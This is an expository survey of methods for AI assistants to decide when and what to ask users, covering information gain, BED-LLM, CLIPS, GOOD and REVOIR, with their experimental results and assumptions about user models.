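To calculate information gain for questions in ordinary language, an assistant needs a set of hypotheses and a probability for each answer under each hypothesis. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used the simplest version. A customer wants one of ten products, such as ten hair oils, and all ten are equally likely at first. GPT-4 writes eight yes-or-no questions and judges which answer to each question fits each product's description. These judgements are treated as probabilities of 0 or 1, so the customer's answer rules out every product that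 doesn't fit it.

If the user's objective fully determines their answer, the user's own uncertainty is zero, so information gain equals the assistant's uncertainty about the answer. The best yes-or-no question then splits the remaining products most evenly. In 150 shopping tasks with simulated customers, an assistant using this rule found the right product more often after three questions than two prompting methods did after four. One of those methods had GPT-4 reason about the best question before asking it. All three methods interpreted the answers the same way, so the improvement came from the questions.

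Information gain is easy to calculate for a fixed list of products. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had the language model generate the possible answers as well as the questions. In a guessing game about animals, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far, writes five questions and answers each question for every animal. A question that divides the animals 10 to 10 scores 1 bit, one that divides them 15 to 5 scores 0.81, and one that divides them 19 to 1 scores 0.29. With GPT-3.5, this method found better questions than asking the model for one question or having it choose among five.

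Kobalczyk and colleagues gave all the listed animals equal weight. Weighting them by the model's own probabilities gave significantly worse results, because the model assigned higher probabilities to certain animals for reasons unrelated to the game. As the game went on, the model also listed more animals that contradicted earlier answers, so a check that removed those animals became important.

They also tested the idea on programming tasks. In one version, each question was a proposed test of the program, which the user confirmed or rejected. In the other, each question was a sample input, and the user supplied the correct output. As the theory predicts, questions with many possible outputs could be more informative than true-or-false ones. They could calculate each question's information gain because a computer could run every candidate program to find its answer, but no comparable method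 exists for a question such as "What do you enjoy reading?"

### How BED-LLM chooses a question

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), named for Bayesian experimental design and large language models, drops the assumption that answers are certain. The paper applies the method to the game 20 Questions, where the objective θ is the secret animal, person or thing, and to conversations about films, where θ is a paragraph describing the user's taste.

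The method needs a *joint model*, which gives a probability to every combination of objective and answer. A language model can supply one in two ways. It can propose an objective and then predict how a user with that objective would answer, or it can predict the answer and then infer the objective. For a Bayesian, the two give the same result. A language model's probabilities generally don't agree:

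$$P_{LM}(\theta)\,P_{LM}(a \mid q, \theta) \;\neq\; P_{LM}(a \mid q)\,P_{LM}(\theta \mid q, a)$$

Choudhury and colleagues use the form on the left, although they change how the model proposes objectives. They use it because information gain requires the entropy of the conditional distribution, the second factor on each side. On the left, this distribution is over a few short answers, such as "yes" and "no", and can be read directly from the model's output probabilities. On the right, it is over objectives, such as a paragraph about someone's taste in films. Such a paragraph can be worded in countless ways, so the entropy would be a poor measure of how well the model understands the user.

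Suppose the assistant has N hypotheses θ₁ to θ_N, all with equal weight. It estimates the information gain of a question q as

$$IG(q) \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_{LM}(a \mid q, \theta_n)\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(P_{LM}(a \mid q, \theta_n)\big)$$

Bıyık and colleagues' robot uses the same formula, but here a language model serves as the user model. The average in the first term is the assistant's prediction of the answer.

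Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game in which the secret person is a man born in the 20th century.

| Candidate question | Assistant's uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty if the person were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
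| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A rule that looks only for an even split would rate the question about metal nearly as highly as the one about Europe. This is the same kind of mistake as volume removal makes, since it can favour a comparison between identical motions. The researchers also give the example of asking film lovers about their favourite ice cream, where the answers would vary widely without revealing anything about films.

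In the game, the model proposes up to 15 questions each turn. Its prompt contains the current hypotheses and an instruction to find questions that divide them roughly evenly. The calculation needs few hypotheses. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined closely, a calculation with ten hypotheses ranked five questions in the same order as one with 85 hypotheses.

### Removing contradictions

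The hypotheses have to fit what the user has already said, but a language model doesn't ensure this by itself. In one game, the answers had established that the secret person was a man associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's list of 15 candidates included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Language models also repeat the same few names. A handful of famous people made up most of the 200 hypotheses sampled independently at one point in a game.

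BED-LLM therefore asks the model for a varied list of hypotheses all at once. It then removes any hypothesis under which the model gives any earlier answer a probability below 0.2. The remaining hypotheses carry over to the next turn, and the model adds new ones if there are too few. All hypotheses on the list get equal weight.

BED-LLM's check is only a rough version of Bayes' rule. Suppose three answers each had a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another. Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 27, but BED-LLM keeps both at equal weight. The check can also be too harsh. If a user gives one wrong answer to which the model assigns a very low probability under the user's true objective, that objective is permanently excluded, because every new hypothesis has to pass the same check.

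Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on guessing 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The questioning model never saw the lists, and another copy of it answered the questions. Compared with plain prompting, BED-LLM raised GPT-4o's success rate within 20 questions from 45% to 93% for animals, 45% to 86% for celebrities and 34% to 64% for things. It also kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers.

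In the film task, an assistant asked five multiple-choice questions, and a language model playing one of 200 users rated its recommendations. The users' profiles came from real film ratings. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in the game. A version of BED-LLM without the second term of the formula did no better than plain prompting.

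### Better questions, better selection or better beliefs?

An assistant can improve by writing better candidate questions, choosing better among them, or drawing better conclusions from the answers. Choudhury and colleagues tested versions of BED-LLM with one part changed, which helps separate these three sources of improvement. The table shows success rates in 20 Questions, averaged over the six models and three sets of targets.

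| Version | What is different | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | – | 70.7% |
| Entropy only | Ignores the uncertainty that remains once the objective is known | 57.6% |
| Even split | Treats every answer as certain | 55.4% |
| Reversed joint model | Predicts the answer, then infers the objective | 42.2% |
| Reasoning in words | The model reasons before writing a question, without calculations | 39.5% |
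| Model's own choice | The model picks from the same candidates as BED-LLM | 38.6% |
| Plain prompting | The model writes one question | 30.3% |
| No check | Keeps hypotheses that contradict earlier answers | 26.8% |

Better candidate questions alone added little in this game. When the model made its own choice from BED-LLM's candidates, with the same checked hypotheses, it did only 8 points better than plain prompting. But all the candidates were yes-or-no questions, and in the study by Handa and colleagues, changing the kind of question made a large difference when GPT-4 interpreted the answers. The methods that calculate information gain mostly use comparisons, yes-or-no questions or multiple choice, so they lose much of what made open questions useful in GATE.

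Choosing questions with the information-gain formula, instead of letting the model choose, raised the success rate by 32 points, with the same candidate questions and the same check on hypotheses. BED-LLM's 40-point lead over plain prompting shrank by about 13 points when the formula left out the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the assistant knew the objective.

Without the check on hypotheses, however, the same selection rule did worse than plain prompting. The assistant may learn nothing about the right hypotheses from a question that evenly divides the wrong ones. The check also helps with the final guess, so worse questions don't explain all of the 44 points lost without it. The gains from selection and from better beliefs can't be added together, since each depends on the other.

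In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses questions. The model consistently did better when the program chose questions by information gain than when it chose them at random, but replacing the program's approximate belief with an exact or nearly exact one did not consistently help. This is compatible with the results for BED-LLM, because the approximate beliefs in this study were already good, whereas BED-LLM's unchecked hypotheses often contradicted what the user had said.

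One of the tasks was to recommend a film after ten comparisons. Training improved the recommended film's average rank from 0.50 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the user's favourite of the 40 available films and 1 is the least liked. To do this well, the model had to learn to write down its estimate of the user's preferences before acting. Versions that imitated only the questions and the final choice gathered much of the information but failed to turn it into good recommendations. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in the study of OPEN, where it learned less than a Bayesian model from the same comparisons. The trained skill also transferred little to a task left out of training.

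### Revising a hypothesis instead of discarding it

BED-LLM can only keep or remove a hypothesis. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) also let the language model revise hypotheses. They aimed to model how people learn rules from examples. Each hypothesis has an English description and a Python program that implements it. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior probability, and running the program shows how well the hypothesis fits the evidence.

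The method is a form of *sequential Monte Carlo*, which represents a belief as a set of hypotheses, called particles, and updates it after each observation. GPT-4 proposes revisions to the current hypotheses based on the new evidence. The method then weights each hypothesis by its prior and its fit to all the evidence, drops improbable ones and duplicates probable ones. The user model can allow for errors, so one contradictory observation doesn't have to eliminate a hypothesis. GPT-4 also proposes new experiments, and the method picks the one with the highest expected information gain.

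In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule, this model matched people's answers better than a Bayesian model designed for that data. But it also shares people's tendency to give early evidence too much weight, whereas an exact Bayesian would reach the same belief whatever the order of the evidence. After seeing the numbers 30, 31 and 33, people and the model both tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick with it when later numbers suggest multiples of three. Reducing the number of hypotheses the model keeps from 70 to 20 reproduced the stronger effect seen in distracted people. An assistant with only a few hypotheses about its user could therefore give too much weight to the user's first answers.

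The test of questions in ordinary language used the shopping assistant again, with a fixed list of products. GPT-4 judged the answers directly because a program usually can't determine whether a shampoo fits what a customer said. Choosing questions by information gain again produced more informative questions than prompting did, but this test didn't involve revising hypotheses about a user.

### What newer models change

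GATE and OPEN used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models ask questions. Later comparisons suggest that better models benefit less from help choosing questions. In the guessing game of Kobalczyk and colleagues, questions chosen by information gain had a much smaller advantage over the model's own questions with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-3.5. In the tests by Choudhury and colleagues, GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 41% to 58% when it reasoned in words before asking, but BED-LLM reached 81% with the same model.

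All six models in those tests came out in 2024, before training for extended reasoning became common. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues left out reasoning models, partly because training rewards those models for a single best answer, while the method needs many plausible hypotheses. They consider it an open question whether future language models could learn to imitate this kind of probabilistic inference without an external calculation.

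The calculation also makes BED-LLM slower. One set of 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. BED-LLM looks only one question ahead, while *CA-BED* (2026) extends the approach to planning over several turns, still using a language model to estimate the probability of each answer. An exact calculation would have to cover every goal a user might have and every reply they might give, so Deng and colleagues train on information gain beforehand to avoid calculating it during a conversation.

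## What happens when a language model is placed inside an assistance game?

Methods such as BED-LLM pick the best question, but they don't determine whether asking is better than acting. An assistance game can make that comparison, but it needs a set of objectives, a user model and a reward for each outcome. Three systems get some of these from a language model. CLIPS uses the language model only to judge how likely the user's words are. GOOD also uses it to write and revise the list of goals. REVOIR uses it for almost everything except the rule for choosing between asking and acting.

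### CLIPS: a fixed set of goals

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, built for tasks in which the user both acts and talks. In one task, a user and a robot share a maze where four coloured gems lie behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The user asks, "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are three red keys.

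The formal game is an assistance game in which the user can speak at any step. The objective, such as holding the yellow gem, comes from a complete list of goals.

The user model assumes that people plan for both players. A simulated user with a given goal works out a nearly efficient joint plan, picks a few important actions from it, such as "the robot hands over key 2", and puts them into a formal command. A language model then turns the command into English. This last step is the model's only job, and it gives the probability P(u | c) of an utterance u for a command c. The belief covers pairs of a goal g and a joint plan π. When the user takes an action a^H and says u, the robot updates it by Bayes' rule:

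$$b'(g,\pi) \propto b(g,\pi)\;P(a^H \mid \pi)\,\sum_c P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi)$$

The words fit all three red keys equally well, but only some of them belong to a sensible plan for someone who has been walking towards the yellow gem. The formula leaves out the robot's own actions because, if they counted as evidence, a robot that had stood still so far would conclude that the user wanted something that required no help.

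To act, the robot minimises the expected cost of finishing the job:

$$a^R = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{g,\pi} b(g,\pi)\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Q_π(s, a) is the remaining cost if the robot takes action a in state s and both players then follow plan π. The calculation therefore assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next action. Under that assumption, a question could only cause a delay, so CLIPS would never choose to ask one, even if questions were among its actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a robot would have to plan over its future beliefs to ask questions well.

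The rule produces good compromises. When a user asks CLIPS to open a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. This is like making a crust that suits all three pies.

On 30 maze problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the user's words and actions, 0.55 when it used only the words, and 0.31 when it used only the actions. People who saw the same problems averaged 0.67, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, averaged 0.29. GPT-4V is an old model and may have failed at the spatial reasoning, so its score isn't good evidence that current models need such a structure. The gain from combining words with actions is more informative, and it also appeared in a simulated household, where the averages were 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone, and 0.25 with actions alone.

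CLIPS goes through every listed goal, plan and command, so it can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes impossible when there are too many. CLIPS also cannot infer a goal that isn't listed.

### GOOD: a list of goals that can grow

In the standard game, θ is fixed from the start and comes from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces θ with a set of goals that can change in size and content at every step. For example, a person planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" only after a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Ma, Qu and colleagues call this an *Open-Universe Assistance Game*, and they call their method for playing it GOOD, short for "goals from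 open-ended dialogue".

An earlier version stayed close to Bayes' rule. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, had a language model play a person who wants cocoa, then a person who wants noodles, and measured how probable each role made the user's words. The list of possible goals also had an "Unspecified" entry, for which the model played a person without any stated goal. This entry lets the assistant detect that its list is missing something. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", neither cocoa nor noodles explains it well, so "Unspecified" ranks highest and the model writes new goals.

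The later version of GOOD no longer uses these probabilities. The language model writes several possible lists of goals, and then repeatedly compares two of them and picks the one that fits the conversation better. The winner gets two winning points and the loser two losing points. If both lists fit equally well, each gets a winning point, and if both fit equally badly, each gets a losing point. With w winning and l losing points, a list's score is

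$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

The assistant treats a list as certain if its score is at least 0.85 and the estimated variance of the score is at most 0.02. A list with three wins and no losses qualifies with a score of 7/8, while a list with one loss needs eight wins.

This score measures how often a list beats the other lists, not the probability that the user wants what is on it. Two contradictory lists can both pass the threshold if they tie with each other and beat the rest. The variance also falls as the model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new.

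In GOOD, the language model is given information about which lists are certain, then chooses the next actions, which can include continuing the dialogue. The system keeps an assistance game's uncertainty about goals, but it has no formula for this choice and never calculates the value of asking a question. Ma and colleagues don't claim that its behaviour is optimal.

In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the method ranked candidate goals well but generated them poorly. When the right goal was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while prompting a model for the most likely goal succeeded in about 60% of cases. When the model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, no better than answering without any list of goals. BED-LLM also depended heavily on the quality of its hypotheses.

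The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task, all with simulated users. In every domain, at least one of GOOD's seven configurations matched or beat assistants that had only the conversation or a summary of it. This comparison favors GOOD, because the other assistants had one configuration each. GOOD's conversations also usually had more rounds, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions rather than from tracking goals.

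Language models graded these experiments. Ma and colleagues also compared a model's grades with human raters' grades on a smaller set. The table shows average scores, in percent, for shopping carts and for the robot's actions.

| Assistant | Carts, human raters | Carts, model judge | Robot, human raters | Robot, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |
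| GOOD with a direct prompt | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |

People rated GOOD 10 to 20 points higher than the assistant without a goal list, which is better evidence for GOOD than the model judge's scores. Ma and colleagues report correlations between the human and model scores of 0.99 for carts and 0.85 for the robot, but each correlation is based on only three pairs of averages. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation of 0.85 or more about one time in six. For the robot, people rated the two versions of GOOD almost the same, while the model judge scored them 28 points apart. In both domains, people and the model judge also disagreed about which version had the better conversations. The model judge's scores can probably be used to compare GOOD with a system without goals, but not to compare the two versions of GOOD.

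### REVOIR: comparing a question with an answer

REVOIR ("rational enquiry via value-of-information reasoning"), by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, keeps a numerical rule for when to ask and uses a language model to estimate the numbers the rule uses.

In their *conversational assistance game*, a state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. The user starts with a request, then the assistant and user take turns. The reward is G(s, θ) − C. G counts only at the end of the conversation and measures how well the final state s serves the user's intent θ. C is the burden of reading and writing messages and of receiving the wrong help. The assistant's answer ends the conversation in one version of the game, while in the other the user can accept or correct it.

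REVOIR begins each turn by updating its particle belief, a set of weighted hypotheses about what the user meant. When it answers factual questions, the language model writes or revises five hypotheses and rates each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the whole conversation. Dividing each rating by the sum of all five gives the weights w₁ to w₅. For example, ratings of 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.

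The model then writes an answer x based on this belief and rates how well x would serve a user with each intent. If the answer ends the conversation, acting is worth

$$V^{act}(b) = \sum_n w_n\,G(x,\theta_n) - C(x)$$

To value a question, REVOIR simulates what would follow. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question q and each hypothesis θₙ, it plays a user with that intent and writes a reply aₙ, which makes 25 imagined replies. It updates the belief as if the reply were real, writes a new answer and rates that too. Asking is worth

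$$V^{ask}(b) = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_n w_n\big[V^{act}(b'_{q,n}) - C(a_n)\big] - C(q) \Big\}$$

where b′_{q,n} is the belief after reply aₙ to question q. REVOIR asks the best question if V^ask is greater than V^act, and otherwise answers. This is the equation for W(b) from the theory of assistance games, cut off after a single question.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. If the weights are 0.6 for the original and 0.4 for the remake, an answer that names only Gwenn is worth 0.6. Asking which film the user means leads to an answer worth 1, so REVOIR should ask when the penalty for the extra messages is below 0.4. An answer that names both actors might be worth 0.9 whichever film the user means, in which case asking could add only 0.1.

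### Information gain as a special case

The same machinery maximises information gain if the assistant's reward is its own certainty. Replace G with log₂ b(θ), the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true intent. If messages are free and the answer ends the conversation, acting is then worth

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta) = -H(b)$$

and asking q is worth the average of the same quantity after the reply, −Σₐ P(a | q) H(b′ₐ). The difference between asking and acting is

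$$H(b) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(b'_a) = IG(q)$$

which is the expected information gain.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this variant, called REIGN, which rescales certainty to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the message costs. In the film example, the belief has 0.97 bits of entropy, and the question would remove all of it. REIGN assigns this reduction the same value whether or not one sentence could name both actors. REIGN uses the same hypotheses and prompts as REVOIR, so comparing the two shows the effect of the reward.

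### Results on ambiguous questions

CondAmbigQA contains 2,000 ambiguous queries, each with several possible intents and an answer for each. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. Messages were not penalized within a word budget, which the researchers varied from 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user to 400 and 200.

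The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model reasons briefly before it asks or answers. Best-of-20 makes 20 such attempts each turn, decides by vote whether to ask or answer, and has a model pick the best attempt that matches that decision.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
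|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Best-of-20 | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 + 0.7 | 0.552 |
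| Model told the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

Even a model with access to the right answer scored only 0.619 when it paraphrased it, so the useful range of scores is narrow. When the answer was final, best-of-20 scored higher than REVOIR did at any budget. Best-of-20 asked as many questions as REVOIR but used about 74,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 21,500 for REVOIR at its largest budget.

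With this small model, REVOIR's calculation hardly improved on plain ReAct's answers for a given number of questions. Plain ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions and 2,600 tokens, while REVOIR at a middle budget scored 0.544 with 4.0 questions and 16,800 tokens. REVOIR's advantage is control over the number of questions, since a smaller budget halved it with little loss of accuracy. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every version of ReAct.

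REVOIR's first two questions raised the score by 0.042 over answering directly, or about 0.02 each. Users who would give up more than about 0.02 points to avoid a question would be better off with the direct answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR offered the best trade-off among the methods they compared once the penalty per question exceeded 0.008 points.

REIGN kept asking questions after its answers had stopped improving, as the theory predicts for an assistant that treats certainty as a goal in itself. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a method that asked until its belief was concentrated enough came close to REVOIR's accuracy but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

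In the same paper, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to ask questions, but it scored 0.451, lower than answering directly. They suspect that its training favoured questions that made a terse reference answer more probable, and that these may not be the questions that help the model give a good answer in its own words.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Human annotators compared 96 pairs of answers, saw no difference in 39, and agreed with the automatic score in 41 of the other 57.

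### Letting the user correct a wrong answer

If the user can correct an answer, acting also brings information. REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value V₀ of the first:

$$V^{act}(b) \approx V_0(b) + (1 - \max_n w_n)\sum_n w_n\big[V_0(b'_n) - C(m_n)\big]$$

Here mₙ is the correction that a user with intent θₙ would write, and b′ₙ is the belief after that correction. The factor in front of the sum is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will correct the answer. It is small when one hypothesis has most of the probability.

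In the film example, answering "Gwenn" has an immediate expected value of 0.6. With probability 0.4, the user explains that they meant the remake, and the second answer is worth 1. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as after a question. But the user always has to reply to a question and has to correct a guess only 40% of the time. So guessing first is better unless a correction, including the trouble of reading a wrong answer, is more than 2.5 times as burdensome as a question.

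REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections became possible. It asked 1.0 instead of 1.9 at the smallest budget, and 2.6 instead of 5.6 at the largest. The total number of questions and corrections fell at every budget except the smallest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. With every other interactive method, the total rose.

Guessing first is right only when mistakes are easy to fix. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either try a repair or ask a person. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 3 to a question, and 10 to a wrong repair, because the robot has to undo a wrong repair and start again. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The break-even point is 59%. If the penalty for a question is 10, the robot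 should never ask.

The user also has to notice the mistake. In a pilot study reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people checked an assistant's recommendations. Six noticed that one recommendation broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed a factual error in another. If users caught three wrong answers in ten, guessing "Gwenn" would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and a question that takes little effort to answer would be clearly better. REVOIR's estimate doesn't account for errors that users miss.

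Clarifying questions can even lead people to correct a model's responses less often. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which had 180 participants, those who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the response and accepted more responses unchanged, including faulty ones.

The simulated user in REVOIR's tests probably errs in the opposite direction, by rejecting too many answers. Human annotators agreed with it on 72 of 89 final answers, but they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 it rejected. A user who complains this readily makes a method that relies on corrections look better than it is.

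### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons for longer works out for itself when to ask questions. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved little and irregularly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers instead of considering whether a question would help.

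Answering without asking can still be a good policy. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher with direct answers than with any interactive method when it reasoned more than minimally. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Like the compromise flight, such a list serves every kind of user fairly well. However, the automatic score didn't deduct for length, so it didn't account for the effort of reading the list.

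### Learning a household's preferences

In the second test, ADAPT, a simulated robot makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. The other methods' scores come from the benchmark's creators, who let those methods ask questions while cooking, whereas REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started.

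| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE (fine-tuned) | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, complete sets, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
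| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With its best settings, REVOIR beat the strongest fine-tuned model by 13 to 15 points and asked about a fifth as many questions. The researchers put the familiar users' true preferences in the prompt as "examples", so the prompt for a familiar user includes that user's own list. The 56.0% for new users is therefore the fairer result.

All three versions of REVOIR use the same rule to decide between asking and acting, so the differences in their performance come from their beliefs. When each hypothesis was a complete set of preferences and the model had no examples, REVOIR did no better than ReAct. Twenty possible preferences can form about a million sets, and six hypotheses cover almost none of them. The better version stores a separate probability p for each preference. To value a breakfast, it adds up p for the preferences the breakfast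 satisfies and divides by the sum of p for all the preferences it satisfies or violates. A breakfast that satisfies a preference with p = 0.9 and violates one with p = 0.3 has a value of 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Storing separate probabilities covers every combination of preferences and lets the assistant ask about a single doubtful one.

### One step ahead, by the model's own estimate

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss cases such as the flight example with 60% reliable replies, where one question has no value but two do. It also separates questions from cooking, which rules out plans such as making the crust and asking about the filling later. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call tests with real users an important next step. Their main findings held when a simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess".

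The reward is also an estimate. REVOIR can't look up the right answer while it decides whether to ask, so the language model rates only whether a draft addresses the intended question, without checking it against known facts. A fluent but false draft can therefore get a high rating, which makes the assistant less likely to ask a clarifying question.

A single language model writes the hypotheses, simulates the replies, drafts the answers and rates them, so a gap in its knowledge affects every number in the comparison. If the 1994 remake is missing from the model's knowledge, no hypothesis will mention it and no simulated user will ask for it. Answering "Gwenn" then looks perfect, and the calculated benefit of asking a question is zero.

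## What does each approach assume about the person who answers?

An assistant's conclusions from an answer depend on its model of the user. REVOIR leaves this to a language model, while the older theories write the user model as a formula, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Active reward learning assumes that the user has a fixed objective, knows what it is, and makes only random errors.

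### From comparisons to almost any behaviour

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the logistic formula to almost anything a person does. They treat behaviour as a choice among options, even if nobody has listed the options. To learn from a behaviour, a robot needs a *choice set* C, which contains everything the person could have done instead. It also needs a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into trajectories, because the reward function scores trajectories and not words or button presses. The probability that a person with objective θ picks option c is then

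$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[R_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[R_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

where β is the rationality coefficient. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Among all user models whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about how people err.

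Switching a robot off is a comparison between two trajectories. The person chooses the one in which the robot stops where it is over the one it would have followed if they had done nothing. When people speak, they choose from all the instructions that the robot treats as possible. "Avoid the rug" corresponds to all the routes that stay off the rug, each equally likely. The robot must already have a way to determine which routes fit a sentence, which is a hard problem in itself.

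Jeon and colleagues consider it a major concern that the robot may have the wrong choice set. Suppose a user is equally likely to want the cheapest flight, the earliest or a direct one, and never makes mistakes. The assistant asks, "Cheapest or earliest?" and the user replies "cheapest". If users feel they have to pick one of the two, those who want a direct flight pick at random, so the reply leaves a probability of 1/3 that the user wants a direct flight. If users feel free to say "neither", the same reply rules out the direct flight.

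People also choose which kind of feedback to give. In one simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every correction led through lava, the person usually switched the robot off, and a robot that took both options into account became more certain that lava was bad. To make this inference, the robot needs an estimate of how well people choose between kinds of feedback.

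### Literal and pragmatic answers

In the comparisons of active reward learning, users consider only which option is better for them. In an assistance game, users can also choose an action because of what the assistant will conclude from it. In the game with paperclips and staples, a user who ignores the robot makes one of each only if the two are worth exactly the same (θ = 0.5). In the optimal pair of policies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, a user who is teaching the robot makes one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the same action implies a range of values instead of a single one.

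Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example that uses demonstrations but works just as well with words. A robot knows that it may use the pavement and thinks there is an even chance that it may also cross the grass. It asks for directions, and its owner says, "Take the pavement." A *literal* user names an acceptable route at random, so one who doesn't mind the grass says this half the time. A robot that expects literal users therefore lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A *pragmatic* robot expects users to teach it what it doesn't know. Such a user would have mentioned the grass if it were allowed, so the robot concludes that the grass is forbidden.

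If the robot doesn't know which kind of user it has, one mistake is safer than the other. Let U be the payoff that user and robot share, H_L and H_T a literal and a teaching user, and R_L and R_P a literal and a pragmatic robot. Then

$$U(H_T, R_P) \ge U(H_T, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the user it expects. The middle one holds because a teaching user, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal user would. So a robot that wrongly expects a literal user does at least as well as one that wrongly expects a teaching user.

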